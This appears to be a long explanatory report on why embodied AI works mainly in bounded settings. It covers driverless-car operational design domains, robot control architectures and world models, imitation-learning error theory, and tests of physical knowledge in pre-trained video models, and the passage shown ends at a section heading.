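# Why embodied AI works mainly in bounded physical settings, and what open-world operation would require

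## Closed and open physical worlds, and how robots are controlled

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a humanoid or a driverless car. It combines robotics, which has had machines in factories since the 1960s, with machine learning. Large pre-trained models now provide much of a robot's vision and language and a growing part of its movement. Most embodied systems are reliable only within limits their makers set in advance, such as a mapped district, a prepared warehouse or a short list of tasks. In 2026 those limits began to shift, as researchers took humanoids into unfamiliar homes and let general-purpose language models direct robots. Whether a limit moved depends on what it consists of and on how the robot's control system turns camera images into motor commands.

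### A scale with several dimensions

A closed world is a setting whose objects, layouts, tasks and events are limited and largely known before the robot starts. In an open world, new objects, layouts, people and events keep appearing, and nobody can list them in advance. Real settings fall between the two, and a setting can be closed in one respect and open in another.

| | Welding cell | Warehouse picking station | Robotaxi district | Family home |
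|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | One fenced cell, measured beforehand | One fixed station | Many streets, all on the map | Different in every house; furniture moves |
| Objects | One known part in a jig | Thousands of products, with new stock arriving | Vehicles, signs, debris, all to be avoided | Nearly anything, including soft, fragile and irreplaceable things |
| Tasks | One sequence of welds | Move an item from bin to box | Drive from one address to another | Whatever the residents think of |
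| People | None inside the fence | A few trained workers | Crowds of strangers | Children, guests, pets |
| Physical conditions | Steady light, known metal | Steady light, varied weights and packaging | Rain, darkness, glare | Liquids, cloth, clutter, wet floors |

The settings in the two middle columns are open in some rows and closed in others, while a home is open in every row. A robotaxi meets more strangers in an hour than a picking robot does in a year, but its only task requires it to avoid touching anything. The picking robot handles objects all day, many of them new to it, but almost everything else in its surroundings stays fixed.

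A robot's surroundings can be open even when its task is fixed. A doctoral dissertation, *Efficient Sensorimotor Learning for Open-world Robot Manipulation* (2025), lists four things that can vary while the task stays the same: the background, the camera's viewpoint, the particular object (a different mug from the one in training) and the spatial layout. The layouts stay within the robot's reach, so even this open world is bounded in one respect. *MessyNav* (2026), which concerns a robot that clears obstacles out of its own path, adds context to the list. The robot should move a packaged extension cord but leave one that is plugged into a socket. The cord is the same in both cases, so a longer catalogue of objects would not help. In the simulated houses of *Hypothesis-driven Model Expansion under Uncertainty for Open-World Robot Planning* (2026), the robot begins without knowing where objects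 are, what properties they have or what its own actions will do to them, all of which an engineer settles in advance for a robot in a welding cell.

### The operating scope, and what happens at its edge

A robot's operating scope is the set of places, tasks and conditions its makers intend it for. The idea is most developed for road vehicles, where it is formally called the operational design domain. SAE J3016, the standard vocabulary of driving automation, defines this as the operating conditions under which a system "is specifically designed to function", including restrictions of environment, geography and time of day, and the presence or absence of particular kinds of road or traffic (quoted in Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026, *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*).

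In practice, a company sets out a vehicle's scope in a document. Draft global rules from the United Nations, which the law firm Sidley summarises in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), would require a manufacturer to describe the geographic limits, the type and condition of the roads, their speed limits, the weather and lighting, and the other road users the vehicle will meet. On 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) circulated a separate draft regulation on approving autonomous vehicles. It counts as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the contracting parties object. A scope can be broad in most respects and still set one or two firm limits. Waymo's *Statement and Map of Operational Design Domain* (2026), which the robotaxi company filed in California, covers every road type, speed limit and hour of the day inside a mapped area, but rules out driverless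 running when snow or ice has built up widely on the road.

The vehicle must also notice when it is about to cross its limits, which is harder than writing them down. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) made this a legal duty in its original text. The driving system must recognise the boundaries of its scope, detect when a condition no longer holds, and anticipate exits. The conditions it has to recognise include rain and snow, time of day, light, fog, lane markings, road category and, where it applies, geographical area. A car can get some of these from a clock or a map, but it has to perceive others, and fog degrades the cameras needed to detect it.

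Using a learned model for perception creates a deeper difficulty. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), whose test case is landing an aircraft by camera, points out that engineers mostly turn to learned models because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. The documented scope may therefore differ from the range of conditions in the training data. For example, the scope may include driving by day, at night and in rain, while the training images contain hardly any wet roads under a low sun. A car on such a road is within its documented scope but still faces distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those it meets in use. A monitor that checks only the listed conditions will not raise an alarm.

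If the system does detect the problem, the European text requires a minimal risk manoeuvre, in which the vehicle slows to a standstill in the safest possible place, normally braking at no more than 4 metres per second squared, and warns an operator if it has one. At that rate, a car travelling at 50 km/h needs about 24 metres to stop. This stable, stopped state is called the minimal risk condition, and the vehicle may leave it only after its own checks or a person confirm that the cause has gone.

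A "minimal risk" manoeuvre can be less safe than the name suggests. Brettin and colleagues describe a driverless car that reaches a construction site outside its scope and asks a remote operator to guide it through. If the connection fails halfway, the operator can no longer steer, and the car's own software wasn't designed to handle the site. Stopping abruptly might cause a rear-end collision. Some of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its link on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another car behind it. On their assumptions, the manoeuvre counted as unsafe. They now propose to let a remotely operated vehicle go only where it can still bring itself to an adequate stop without the link.

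A vehicle can call on a person in two ways. In remote assistance, the person supplies information or advice and the vehicle keeps driving itself. In remote driving, which is teleoperation in the strict sense, the person steers and brakes from a distance. The 2022 European text allows the first and forbids the second. Both need a working link and a free operator. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stopped in intersections and traffic lanes. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that experts suspected a loss of mobile service. Waymo's explanation, which the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith reproduces in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, was instead that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day but sometimes asked for confirmation first, and the requests piled up faster than staff could answer them.

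Under safety guidance from the University of York, a developer must show that the vehicle operates safely inside the defined conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state or hands control back to a human driver. If the developer cannot show that the vehicle is safe enough within those conditions, the guidance suggests restricting them further.

### Policies and world models

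A robot's policy is the function that maps what it senses to what it does next. Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, writes it as $\pi(a_t \mid s_t)$, the probability of choosing action $a_t$ in state $s_t$. The robot's surroundings then change according to $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, the probability of each possible next state given the current state and action.

A world model is the robot's own approximation of that second rule. *Grounded world models in biological organisms and future embodied AI* (Pezzulo, Nuzzi and colleagues, 2026) reduces it to latent states, which the robot cannot observe directly, and a transition model that depends on the robot's actions. The states have to be latent because sensors give only a partial view. For example, a cup behind a cereal box is still there, but the robot's camera cannot show the cup or how much tea is in it.

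*A Comprehensive Survey on World Models for Embodied AI* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual mathematical form, a cycle of guessing and correcting. Here $z_t$ is the robot's estimate of the hidden state and $o_t$ is its sensor data.

1. Before looking, the model predicts the new state from the old one and the last action: $p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$.
2. After looking, it revises the estimate in the light of the observation: $q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t)$.
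3. From the revised state it reconstructs the observation: $p(o_t \mid z_t)$.

Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises the gap between the first step and the second. A model that has closed this gap can run the first step repeatedly, without new observations, to predict where a series of actions would lead. Oh calls such a model explicit because other software can query it. The term "world model" also covers implicit models, which are regularities that a large network has absorbed without exposing a separate function for predicting the next state. Much of the disagreement over whether language models have a world model comes from switching between these two senses.

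What a system can do with a world model depends on how detailed the model is. A coarse world model captures what things are and roughly where they are, but leaves out the geometry, forces and timing needed for physical contact. For example, captioning a photograph of a half-full cup on a table requires only the word "cup", but to pick the cup up, a robot needs to know its position to within a few millimetres, its weight, the friction of its surface, and what is inside.

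Each of these changes the movement but not the caption. If two fingers each press with force $N$ on a surface with friction coefficient $\mu$, they can hold a weight of at most $2\mu N$. A 350-gram mug with 150 grams of tea in it weighs 4.9 newtons, so at $\mu = 0.5$ each finger must press with at least 4.9 newtons. If the glaze is wet and the friction coefficient halves, the minimum doubles to 9.8 newtons, which could crumple a paper cup. The contents limit how fast the arm may accelerate. Under a steady sideways acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, the liquid's surface tilts by about 12 degrees, which raises one edge by about 8 millimetres in a cup 8 centimetres wide. This spills a brimming cup but not a half-full one.

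Pezzulo and colleagues use a similar case, the request to pass a cup carefully because it is fragile. Acting on this request requires not only understanding the sentence but also knowing whether the cup is within reach, how it behaves in the hand and what would break it. Li and colleagues similarly argue that coarse or mainly two-dimensional layouts lack the geometric detail needed to handle objects that hide one another or to plan around shapes. How much detail is needed depends on the task, though, and a robot that only has to steer around the table can treat the cup as a blob.

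### Four ways to control a robot

In **scripted motion**, an engineer works out a trajectory once and the robot replays it. This method is hard to beat in a welding cell, where a jig holds each part in the same place and the robot needs no world model. Outside such a cell it is brittle. The humanoid maker Figure writes in *Introducing Helix 02* that most of the jumping and dancing humanoids of recent years replay motions planned offline with little feedback, so the behaviour collapses if an object shifts. A traditional workaround is a state machine, a fixed chart of stages (walk, stop, stabilise, reach, grasp, walk again) with a separate controller for each. Figure, which sells an alternative, calls the handovers between controllers slow and brittle, and the chart does lack stages for events its designer did not foresee.

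A **vision-language-action model (VLA)** is a neural network that maps camera images and an instruction to robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model already trained on large amounts of text and images, then train it on recordings of robots at work. *From World Action Models to Embodied Brains* (Liang, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) traces how these models developed. RT-2, from 2023, learned from vision-language data and robot trajectories together and produced its movements as tokens, the units in which a language model writes text. The later π0 generates continuous movements instead. A VLA can use general knowledge when acting, so a robot may recognise an object that appeared in none of the robot recordings.

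The policy does not supply a forecast. Liang and colleagues write that a policy can select a good motion without exposing which preconditions the motion relies on, what change it should produce, or why a nearby alternative would be unsafe. They consider this acceptable for narrow reactive skills but a bottleneck for long tasks and for recovering from mistakes. The outputs also depend on the robot's body. Changing the gripper or the controller can change what the network has to predict, so skill learned on one robot does not automatically transfer to another.

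**Planning with a learned world model.** The robot predicts the results of possible actions before it acts. In one version, model-predictive control, the system estimates the current state, proposes several action sequences, and uses the world model to predict the outcome of each. It scores these outcomes against the goal, executes the start of the best sequence, then observes again and replans. DreamerV3, a well-known system of this family, instead trains a policy on experience generated by its world model, and the policy then acts without searching at every step.

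Knowledge of how the world responds is useful in open settings because, as Oh notes, it can be applied to a new task by changing only the goal, whereas a policy learned by trial and error for one reward has to be learned again. Li and colleagues observe that small errors accumulate over a long predicted sequence, and that computation grows in proportion to the sequence's length when the model predicts one step at a time. Liang and colleagues argue that a generated video that looks right is a weak basis for decisions if it does not separate feasible actions from infeasible ones, while a bare estimate of contact or risk can be valuable if it changes what the robot does. They focus on "world action models", which explicitly predict the consequences of a candidate action and in some versions also produce the action.

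**A language model that calls ready-made skills.** Engineers prepare a library of routines, such as navigate, pick, place and open drawer, each of which takes a target and reports whether it worked. The language model uses the request and the scene to choose which routine to call next. SayCan, an early example from 2022, matched the language model's proposals against what the robot could physically do at that moment. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) puts a current general-purpose model in the same role on a humanoid. This design lets the language model handle open-ended tasks and places without having to compute grip forces. But the robot is limited to the routines in its library, and if "pick" fails on a wet mug, the language model can only call it again or choose another routine.

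Real systems mix these designs freely. A skill in the library may itself be a VLA, or a script.

### Three layers at three speeds

Huh and colleagues describe a stack of three layers as common in humanoids, with System 2 at the top, System 1 in the middle and System 0 at the bottom. The labels System 2 and System 1 echo psychologists' terms for slow and fast thinking. *GR00T N1* (2025), NVIDIA's open model for humanoids, has the upper two layers. Figure's robots run all three at typical rates. The company reported 7 to 9 updates a second for the top layer of its original model, introduced in *Helix*, and its rates for the lower two layers are for the successor, Helix 02.

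| Layer | What it does | Updates per second | Time between updates | Distance a dropped cup falls in that time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System 2: slow reasoning | Interprets the scene and the instruction, sets the next goal | About 8 | 125 ms | 7.7 cm |
| System 1: visuomotor policy | Turns camera images, touch and joint positions into target positions for the joints | 200 | 5 ms | 0.12 mm |
| System 0: balance and joint control | Drives the motors to follow those targets and keeps the robot upright | 1,000 | 1 ms | 0.005 mm |

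The last column shows why one large model cannot simply do everything. Larger networks take longer to compute an answer, and objects keep moving in the meantime. If a mug begins to slip, a layer that updates eight times a second may not detect it until the mug is well on its way to the floor. A layer that updates 200 times a second can tighten the grip after the mug has slipped a fraction of a millimetre, provided it has touch sensors and has learned to recognise slipping.

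Balance has even stricter timing requirements. A standing humanoid behaves roughly like a pole balanced on its end, and with its centre of mass 0.9 metres up, an uncorrected lean grows by a factor of about 2.7 every 0.3 seconds. The lean grows by half between updates of the slow layer, but by only a third of one per cent between updates of the fast layer. System 0 in Helix 02 is therefore small, with 10 million parameters against the billions typical of a vision-language model. Its only inputs are the state of the joints and the motion of the body, and Figure trained it entirely in simulation to track more than 1,000 hours of human movement. Control in cars is divided in a similar way, though less sharply. The European regulation separates "operational" functions such as emergency braking, which work in milliseconds, from "tactical" ones such as choosing a lane, which work in seconds.

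Broad knowledge of the world, such as what a mug is for or that tea stains carpets, thus sits mainly in the slowest layer. The faster layers handle physical contact, and they draw mostly on robot recordings and simulation. A robot can therefore plan a task correctly and still be unable to carry it out, and a better language model in the top layer does not by itself fix that.

Robots also differ in which control layers they need to stop safely. A car that loses its upper layers can brake and stand still, but a humanoid with one foot in the air and a pan of hot water in its hands can't safely freeze in that position. It needs its fastest layer to keep working until it has come to a safe stop.

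## What theory says about acting in an open environment

Part of the difficulty of open settings follows from simple arithmetic and a few theorems, which would apply to any robot body. Several of the theorems assume a nearly closed world, so they may understate the difficulty.

### How small errors compound

Most learned robot policies begin with imitation. People demonstrate a task, often by teleoperation, and a network learns to produce the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. The simplest form, behavioural cloning, is ordinary supervised learning, which assumes that the situations a model meets in use come from the same distribution as its training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, pointed out that an imitating policy itself breaks this assumption, because its actions determine what it sees next. A car trained on recordings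 of a careful driver has thousands of views from the middle of the lane and perhaps none from the verge, so if a steering error takes it there, it may have no example to follow.

The resulting cost can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose a task takes $T$ steps and each step costs something between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible). The policy errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, as long as it is still in situations the demonstrator visited. In the worst case a single error leaves it lost for good, so an error at the first step costs $T$, an error at the second costs $T-1$, and so on. The expected extra cost is then at most

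$$\varepsilon T + \varepsilon (T-1) + \dots + \varepsilon = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le \varepsilon T^2.$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the sum is about 5. A policy that made errors at the same rate but got back on course immediately would accumulate a total error of only $\varepsilon T = 0.1$. The quadratic bound is tight, since total error does grow quadratically with $T$ in some problems. But it describes the worst case, and a task in which most errors correct themselves will stay far below it.

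Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, which trains the policy on the states it reaches by itself:

1. An expert demonstrates the task, and the policy learns from the demonstrations.
2. The policy runs and drifts into situations of its own making.
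3. The expert labels each of those situations with the action they would have taken there.
4. The new examples join the old ones, the policy retrains on the whole set, and the cycle repeats.

After enough rounds, at least one of the resulting policies has an extra cost of about $uT\varepsilon$, plus a constant, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate in the states the policies reach and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If the expert can always get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the extra cost grows only in proportion to $T$. If one wrong action can ruin everything that follows, $u$ may be as large as $T$, and the bound is quadratic again. For $\varepsilon$ to be small, some policy in the class being trained must be able to do well in all the states these policies reach.

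Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart-racing game and on Super Mario Bros., where a crash does no damage. On a physical robot, the second step means letting an unfinished policy make mistakes with real objects, and the third requires a person who can say what the right motor command would have been. DAgger also addresses only the distribution shift that a policy causes through its own actions, not the shift caused by moving to a house with different furniture.

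The $\varepsilon T^2$ bound counts each action as either right or wrong. This suits a chess move or a word, but no robot reproduces a joint angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows that with continuous actions, error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when disturbances die out on their own and the expert behaves smoothly and predictably. In the proof, the learner has too few demonstrations to tell which of two possible worlds it is in. Each world has its own expert, whose way of steering stabilises that world but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be stable in both, but it would not imitate either expert. Whatever policy the learner settles on, small errors compound in one of the two worlds. For discrete outputs such as text, by contrast, earlier theory shows that error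 grows at most polynomially, and in some cases the usual training objective removes this growth.

This result covers only simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state and use no memory. It does not hold if the demonstrations spread widely enough around the ideal path to show the learner what the expert does when slightly off course. It also assumes that the learner doesn't know how the world responds to its actions. Methods that use this knowledge can avoid the blow-up, though they may be too slow to use. But if the system may itself be unstable, as a standing humanoid is, no method that learns only from narrow demonstrations can rule out the blow-up.

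Robot builders found a partial solution by experiment. Nearly every large robot policy now predicts a short sequence of actions, called a chunk, and executes some or all of it before taking a new observation. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) found that on 90 simulated tasks, a policy did as well as a chunking one if it chose a single action at a time from an observation several steps old. They attribute this partly to older observations containing less of the policy's own recent error. Human demonstrators also react with a delay, so their actions were easiest to predict from what they had seen about ten steps earlier. The drawback of chunking is that the robot briefly can't respond to changes around it, which matters more when a child may reach into the workspace.

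*Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) offers a guarantee that long enough action chunks prevent errors from growing exponentially, provided that disturbances fade at a fixed rate while a chunk plays out. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested that condition by injecting small action errors into twelve simulated manipulation tasks and tracking them. The error clearly shrank in few states and clearly grew in more, but most measurements were too small or too noisy to classify. At the median rate, an error grows by a factor of about 1.2 over 24 steps in human demonstrations of moving a can, and about 1.5 in demonstrations of fitting a square nut onto a rod. These rates are mild, and the growth tends to come early, so they can't be extrapolated reliably to a long task. Letting the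 policy observe again after every step rarely turned growth into clear shrinkage. Goyal concludes that developers have to train recovery explicitly and cannot expect it to emerge from imitation.

### Long tasks and the value of recovery

Suppose tidying a kitchen takes 50 steps and a robot gets each one right 99% of the time. If the steps are independent and any failure ends the task, the robot finishes with probability $0.99^{50}$, or 60.5%. Now suppose it detects 80% of its failures and retries once, again with a 99% chance of success. Each step then succeeds with probability $0.99 + 0.01 \times 0.8 \times 0.99 = 0.99792$, and the whole task succeeds with probability 90.1%.

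| First-try success per step | Failures noticed and retried once | Chance of completing 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | None | 60.5% |
| 99% | 80% | 90.1% |
| 99% | 95% | 97.1% |
| 99.8% | None | 90.5% |
| 97% | None | 21.8% |
| 97% | 95% | 88.9% |

To match the second row's completion rate without recovery, the robot would have to fail about a fifth as often, on one step in 500. A robot that fails on 3% of steps but catches nearly all its failures finishes far more often than one that fails on 1% and catches none. Unlimited retries would raise the second row's completion rate only to 90.4%, because nearly all the remaining losses come from failures the robot did not notice. Past a certain point, then, improving the robot's ability to tell whether the mug is in the cupboard helps more than improving its grasp.

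The same arithmetic favours short tasks. A picking robot that succeeds at each step 99% of the time will complete a five-step job 95% of the time, even if it cannot recover from errors, and a failure on one item does not carry over to the next.

The calculation overstates how much retrying helps. A mug that slipped because it was wet will probably slip again, so the second attempt is more likely to fail than the first. If a retry works only half the time, the 90.1% falls to 74%. The calculation also assumes that a failed step leaves the world unchanged. A failure that the robot notices but cannot undo, such as a broken glass, has to be counted with the unnoticed ones. DAgger's factor $u$ expresses the same limit, since errors do little harm only as long as something can correct them.

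### Where physical action differs from text

A language model also chooses one output after another, and its errors can compound over a long chain of reasoning in the same way. The comparison matters because the hope for general-purpose robots rests largely on repeating the success of large-scale training on text. Physical action adds several difficulties, most of which are present in text generation only in a weaker form.

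A robot's cameras miss much of what determines the outcome of its actions, whereas a language model receives all the text it has to continue, though not its user's intentions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) gives a minimal example with three states and two actions, which a childproof cupboard can illustrate. To open it, the robot has to press a hidden latch and then pull, but the door looks the same before and after the press. A policy that maps each image to one fixed action will press forever or pull forever. Remembering the last action solves the problem, and so does choosing actions at random, since a pull will eventually follow a press. Random actions are harmless on a cupboard door but could be dangerous on the controls of a gas hob. Many world models therefore keep a running summary of past observations and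 actions, which Oh describes as the means of inferring what the sensors don't show.

Contact changes the forces on a robot abruptly. An arm that hovers 2 millimetres above a table exerts no force on it. If its controller aims 2 millimetres below the surface and the arm has a stiffness of 10 newtons per millimetre, it presses with 20 newtons, roughly the weight of a two-litre bottle of water. A 2-millimetre error therefore produces a large force below the surface and none above it. The theorems of Simchowitz and colleagues assume smooth dynamics, so they do not cover contact, even in their favourable cases. An error made in mid-air may also grow at a different rate from one made while pushing a plug into a socket, which is why Goyal measured growth state by state. In text, one wrong word can reverse the meaning of a sentence, but the model or an editor can still delete it.

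Many physical outcomes can't be undone. A robot cannot unspill bleach or restore a broken vase, and in such cases $u$ grows with the length of the remaining task and DAgger's advantage disappears. Software has irreversible actions too, such as deleting a database without a backup, but they usually require one of a small number of commands, which a developer can list and guard. In a kitchen, almost any movement can have irreversible effects if it is fast enough and close enough to the wrong object.

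People and animals adjust their plans to a robot's behaviour, so the probability of each outcome can change even when the state and the action are the same. Most of the theory treats that probability as fixed. Pedestrians who learn that a driverless car always gives way may step out more readily, and data from the car's first month would then no longer reflect how they behave.

Events that are individually rare can also be frequent in total. If homes had 10,000 kinds of unusual event, each with a one-in-a-million chance per hour, one would occur every 100 hours on average, or about once a month for a robot that works three hours a day. A developer who recorded 100,000 hours of training data would see only about 950 of the 10,000 kinds, and one of the remaining kinds would still occur about every 110 hours. Ten times as much data would lengthen that interval only to about 270 hours. The equal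 probabilities are artificial, but any long list of rare events has the same effect, and it also determines how many trials a developer needs to show that a robot is safe.

In *Why General-Purpose Robots Cannot Be Pretrained*, the roboticist Jun Jin argues that there is no end to the rare situations a robot could face. Jin lists seven things that vary from job to job: the object, the scene, the robot's body, its gripper or tool, the task, the wording of the instruction, and dynamics such as friction or human interference. A slight change in one of them can take a familiar task outside the training data. If each had only ten distinct values, there would be ten million combinations. But this count overstates the difficulty, because a policy that has learned to handle wet objects and mugs may not need training on wet mugs, and a robot can respond to many strange events with the same few reactions,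 such as stopping. How far policies can combine learned skills is an empirical question, and Jin concedes that nobody knows how much robot data would be enough.

### Whether a capable agent needs a world model

A robot can't have seen every event in advance, but it might predict new ones if it has learned how the world works. Researchers have long disagreed about whether it needs to learn this. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about one version of the question.

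Their agent accepts a goal and chooses actions to reach it. A goal may be a chain of sub-goals (go to the machine, open the panel, replace the fuse), and it may offer alternatives (repair the machine or alert an engineer). The agent counts as competent up to depth $n$, with failure rate $\delta$, if for every goal of up to $n$ sub-goals it succeeds at least $1-\delta$ times as often as the best possible agent would. The theorem states that the behaviour of such an agent determines an approximate world model. For the probability $P$ that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, anyone who can set the agent goals and watch its choices can compute an estimate $\hat{P}$ with

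$$|\hat{P} - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The proof shows how to estimate transition probabilities from an agent's choices between goals. To estimate how often a wet mug slips from the gripper, for example, the experimenter has the agent choose between two goals for the next 100 lifts, either at most $k$ slips or more than $k$. The agent must commit to one with its first move. A competent agent must usually pick the more likely goal, so its choice switches at a value of $k$ close to 100 times the true probability of a slip. The experimenter varies $k$ to find the switch, then repeats the procedure for every other transition.

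The bound tightens as goals get longer. With $\delta = 0.1$ and $P = 0.5$, the error is at most 0.11 for goals of 50 sub-goals and 0.03 for goals of 500. The bound is looser for rare transitions, relative to their probability. For a mishap with a probability of 0.01, the bound at 50 sub-goals is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. An agent can therefore be competent by this standard without having learned that the mishap can happen, even if it is as serious as a fire.

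The theorem does not apply to agents with short horizons. Richens and colleagues prove that an agent can be optimal for every goal it must achieve with its next action, even if nothing about the transition probabilities can be inferred from its behaviour. A machine that repeats one brief skill in a fenced cell is close to this case, so the theorem gives no reason to expect it to have a world model. The need to learn one comes from varied goals with several stages, like those people would set a robot at home.

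The theorem also doesn't require an explicit simulator. It shows that the information could be extracted from the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. A VLA with no forecasting component could therefore satisfy the theorem if it were competent enough. The researchers also tried the extraction on agents in a random artificial world with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's condition, but the recovered models were still accurate on average and improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

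The theorem is hard to apply to a house because it assumes that the environment has a finite set of states, that the probabilities of moving between them never change, that the agent observes everything, and that every state can be reached from every other. The last condition rules out irreversible changes, such as breaking a vase. An environment that meets all four conditions is a closed world in most respects. Richens and colleagues expect realistic environments to demand more of an agent, which is plausible but not part of the proof. The theorem also covers only new goals in a familiar environment. For agents that have to cope with new environments, they point to a related result with a strictly stronger requirement, that the agent also needs causal knowledge.

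Cifuentes removed two of the restrictions by extending the theorem to agents that act partly at random and to environments they observe only in part. The goals in this extension refer to the true hidden state, so an agent can reach one without being able to tell. In the proof, the best strategy after the first move is to wander at random until the required events happen, which works only because there is no time limit. Cifuentes notes that the result might be false if slowness were penalized, and that an agent whose goals referred only to what it observes would not always need to know the underlying world. Robots have limited battery life and their owners need tasks finished in reasonable time, so the case that matters most for them, where time is limited, is still open.

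The opposing view is older. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, Brooks (1991) wrote that complete internal models of the world, "besides being impossible to obtain, are not at all necessary" for competent action. He was criticising mobile robots such as Shakey, built in California in the late 1960s, which sensed a room, built a model of it, planned a path inside the model and then moved. These robots worked in specially prepared, almost motionless surroundings and were extremely slow, mostly because of the perception and modelling. One of them, the Stanford Cart, lost track of its position when the sun moved and the shadows shifted. Brooks proposed robots made of many simple behaviours, each connected directly to the sensors. In the phrase associated with him, the world is its own best model. A robot that keeps looking doesn't need to remember where the chair was, and it makes no predictions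 that could turn out wrong.

This explains much about present machines, such as how the fast layers of a humanoid can correct a slipping grip or a lean without using a map of the room. Brooks also observed that most of what people do all day is routine activity in benign surroundings and involves little planning. His approach works best when the robot can sense the information it needs at that moment, and when it can correct a wrong move with another move. A robot vacuum that bumps into a table leg and turns away meets both conditions.

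Brooks and Richens and his colleagues contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Brooks rejected complete models that a program builds and consults, while the theorem yields an implicit model, which may miss rarer transitions if the agent is imperfect. A useful model can also be partial by design. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) describes models that cover different components of the world, at whatever level of abstraction the decision requires. The two positions do conflict over long and varied goals. Within its assumptions, the theorem rules out competence at such goals through reactions alone, without learning how the world responds. Brooks doubted that adding a reasoning system on top of reactive layers would help much, and expected it only to push the limits of reasoning back a little. Today's layered humanoids have roughly that design, with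 a far stronger reasoner than any he could have tested.

His advice fails when outcomes are irreversible, because constant sensing tells a robot only what has happened and sometimes what has begun to happen. To learn from a shelf itself whether it will hold a stack of plates, a robot would have to load it, and the plates could break if the shelf gave way.

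## Tests of what pre-trained models know about the physical world

A robot that could predict how a shelf responds to a stack of plates would not need to load the shelf to find out. Large models trained on video and text are the most likely source of such predictions, and researchers have tested them in many ways, mostly without a robot. The results seem to conflict, partly because the tests measure different abilities. Some measure whether a model can produce or recognise events that look physically possible. Others measure whether it predicts what really happens, including in situations outside its training range. For control, a robot also has to predict the effect of a particular action. A video of a mug sliding across a table may look plausible but be wrong, because the real mug would tip over. A model that correctly predicts the tipping may still be unable to predict whether a gentler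 push would have avoided it.

Knowledge of textbook physics is no longer the main limit on embodied AI. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts corrected faulty questions and grading in leading benchmarks of written physics problems. GPT-5.6 Sol then answered close to 90% of the questions correctly on all but one benchmark. Written problems give the masses and the friction coefficient, but a robot in a kitchen has to work them out from what it sees and feels.

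### Recognising possible and impossible events

*WorldModelBench* (2025) scores generated videos for plausibility with five yes-or-no checks. The checks require that objects not start moving without a force, deform for no reason, pass through each other or float, and that liquids flow naturally. Current generators do well on it, with *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) reporting average scores between 4.35 and 4.50 out of 5 for four open models.

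A high score on these five checks can overstate what a model knows about the physical world. A video in which nothing happens can pass all five, even if something should have happened in the scene. The text prompt may also supply the answer. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) gives the example of an apple that may fall in a video because the model captures the scene's dynamics or simply because the prompt specified the fall.

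A stricter test borrows from developmental psychology. Infants look longer at events that break physical laws, and researchers similarly measure a model's "surprise" at such events. IntPhys 2, from Meta's research group FAIR, tests whether models can tell possible from impossible events in simulated scenes, where guessing gives 50% accuracy. It covers permanence (objects don't vanish), immutability (their properties don't change), continuity (they don't jump from place to place) and solidity (they don't pass through each other). According to Meta FAIR's *Leaderboard*, the held-out part has 344 videos with moving cameras and complex backgrounds, and the group keeps the answers private.

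*When Does Latent Prediction Error Support Physical Surprise Claims* (2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns by predicting abstract representations of missing parts of videos instead of their pixels. The researchers trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, on the model's internal activity. The probe distinguished possible from impossible events with about 58% accuracy and identified which of four visual styles a clip had with about 98% accuracy. The two tasks differ too much to directly compare how much the model encodes about each.

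*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) used a similar method and found that the internal representations of three video generators did about as well as several video encoders on IntPhys 2. All scored between roughly 55% and 68%, well below their results on older, simpler tests. This complicates an earlier finding, repeated in *Predicting Sight and Sound for Audio-Visual Perception, World Modeling and Intuitive Physics* (2026), that models like V-JEPA develop intuitive physics while pixel generators and multimodal language models stay near chance. The earlier work measured which events surprised a model. A generator may hold some physical information internally that does not show up in that measure or in its videos.

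Neither method is decisive. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses, and it can miss information stored in a form too complicated for it to read. When researchers add up surprise over a whole video, they cannot tell whether the model reacted to the violation or to something else in the scene, a problem that *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026) examines.

### Prediction outside the training range

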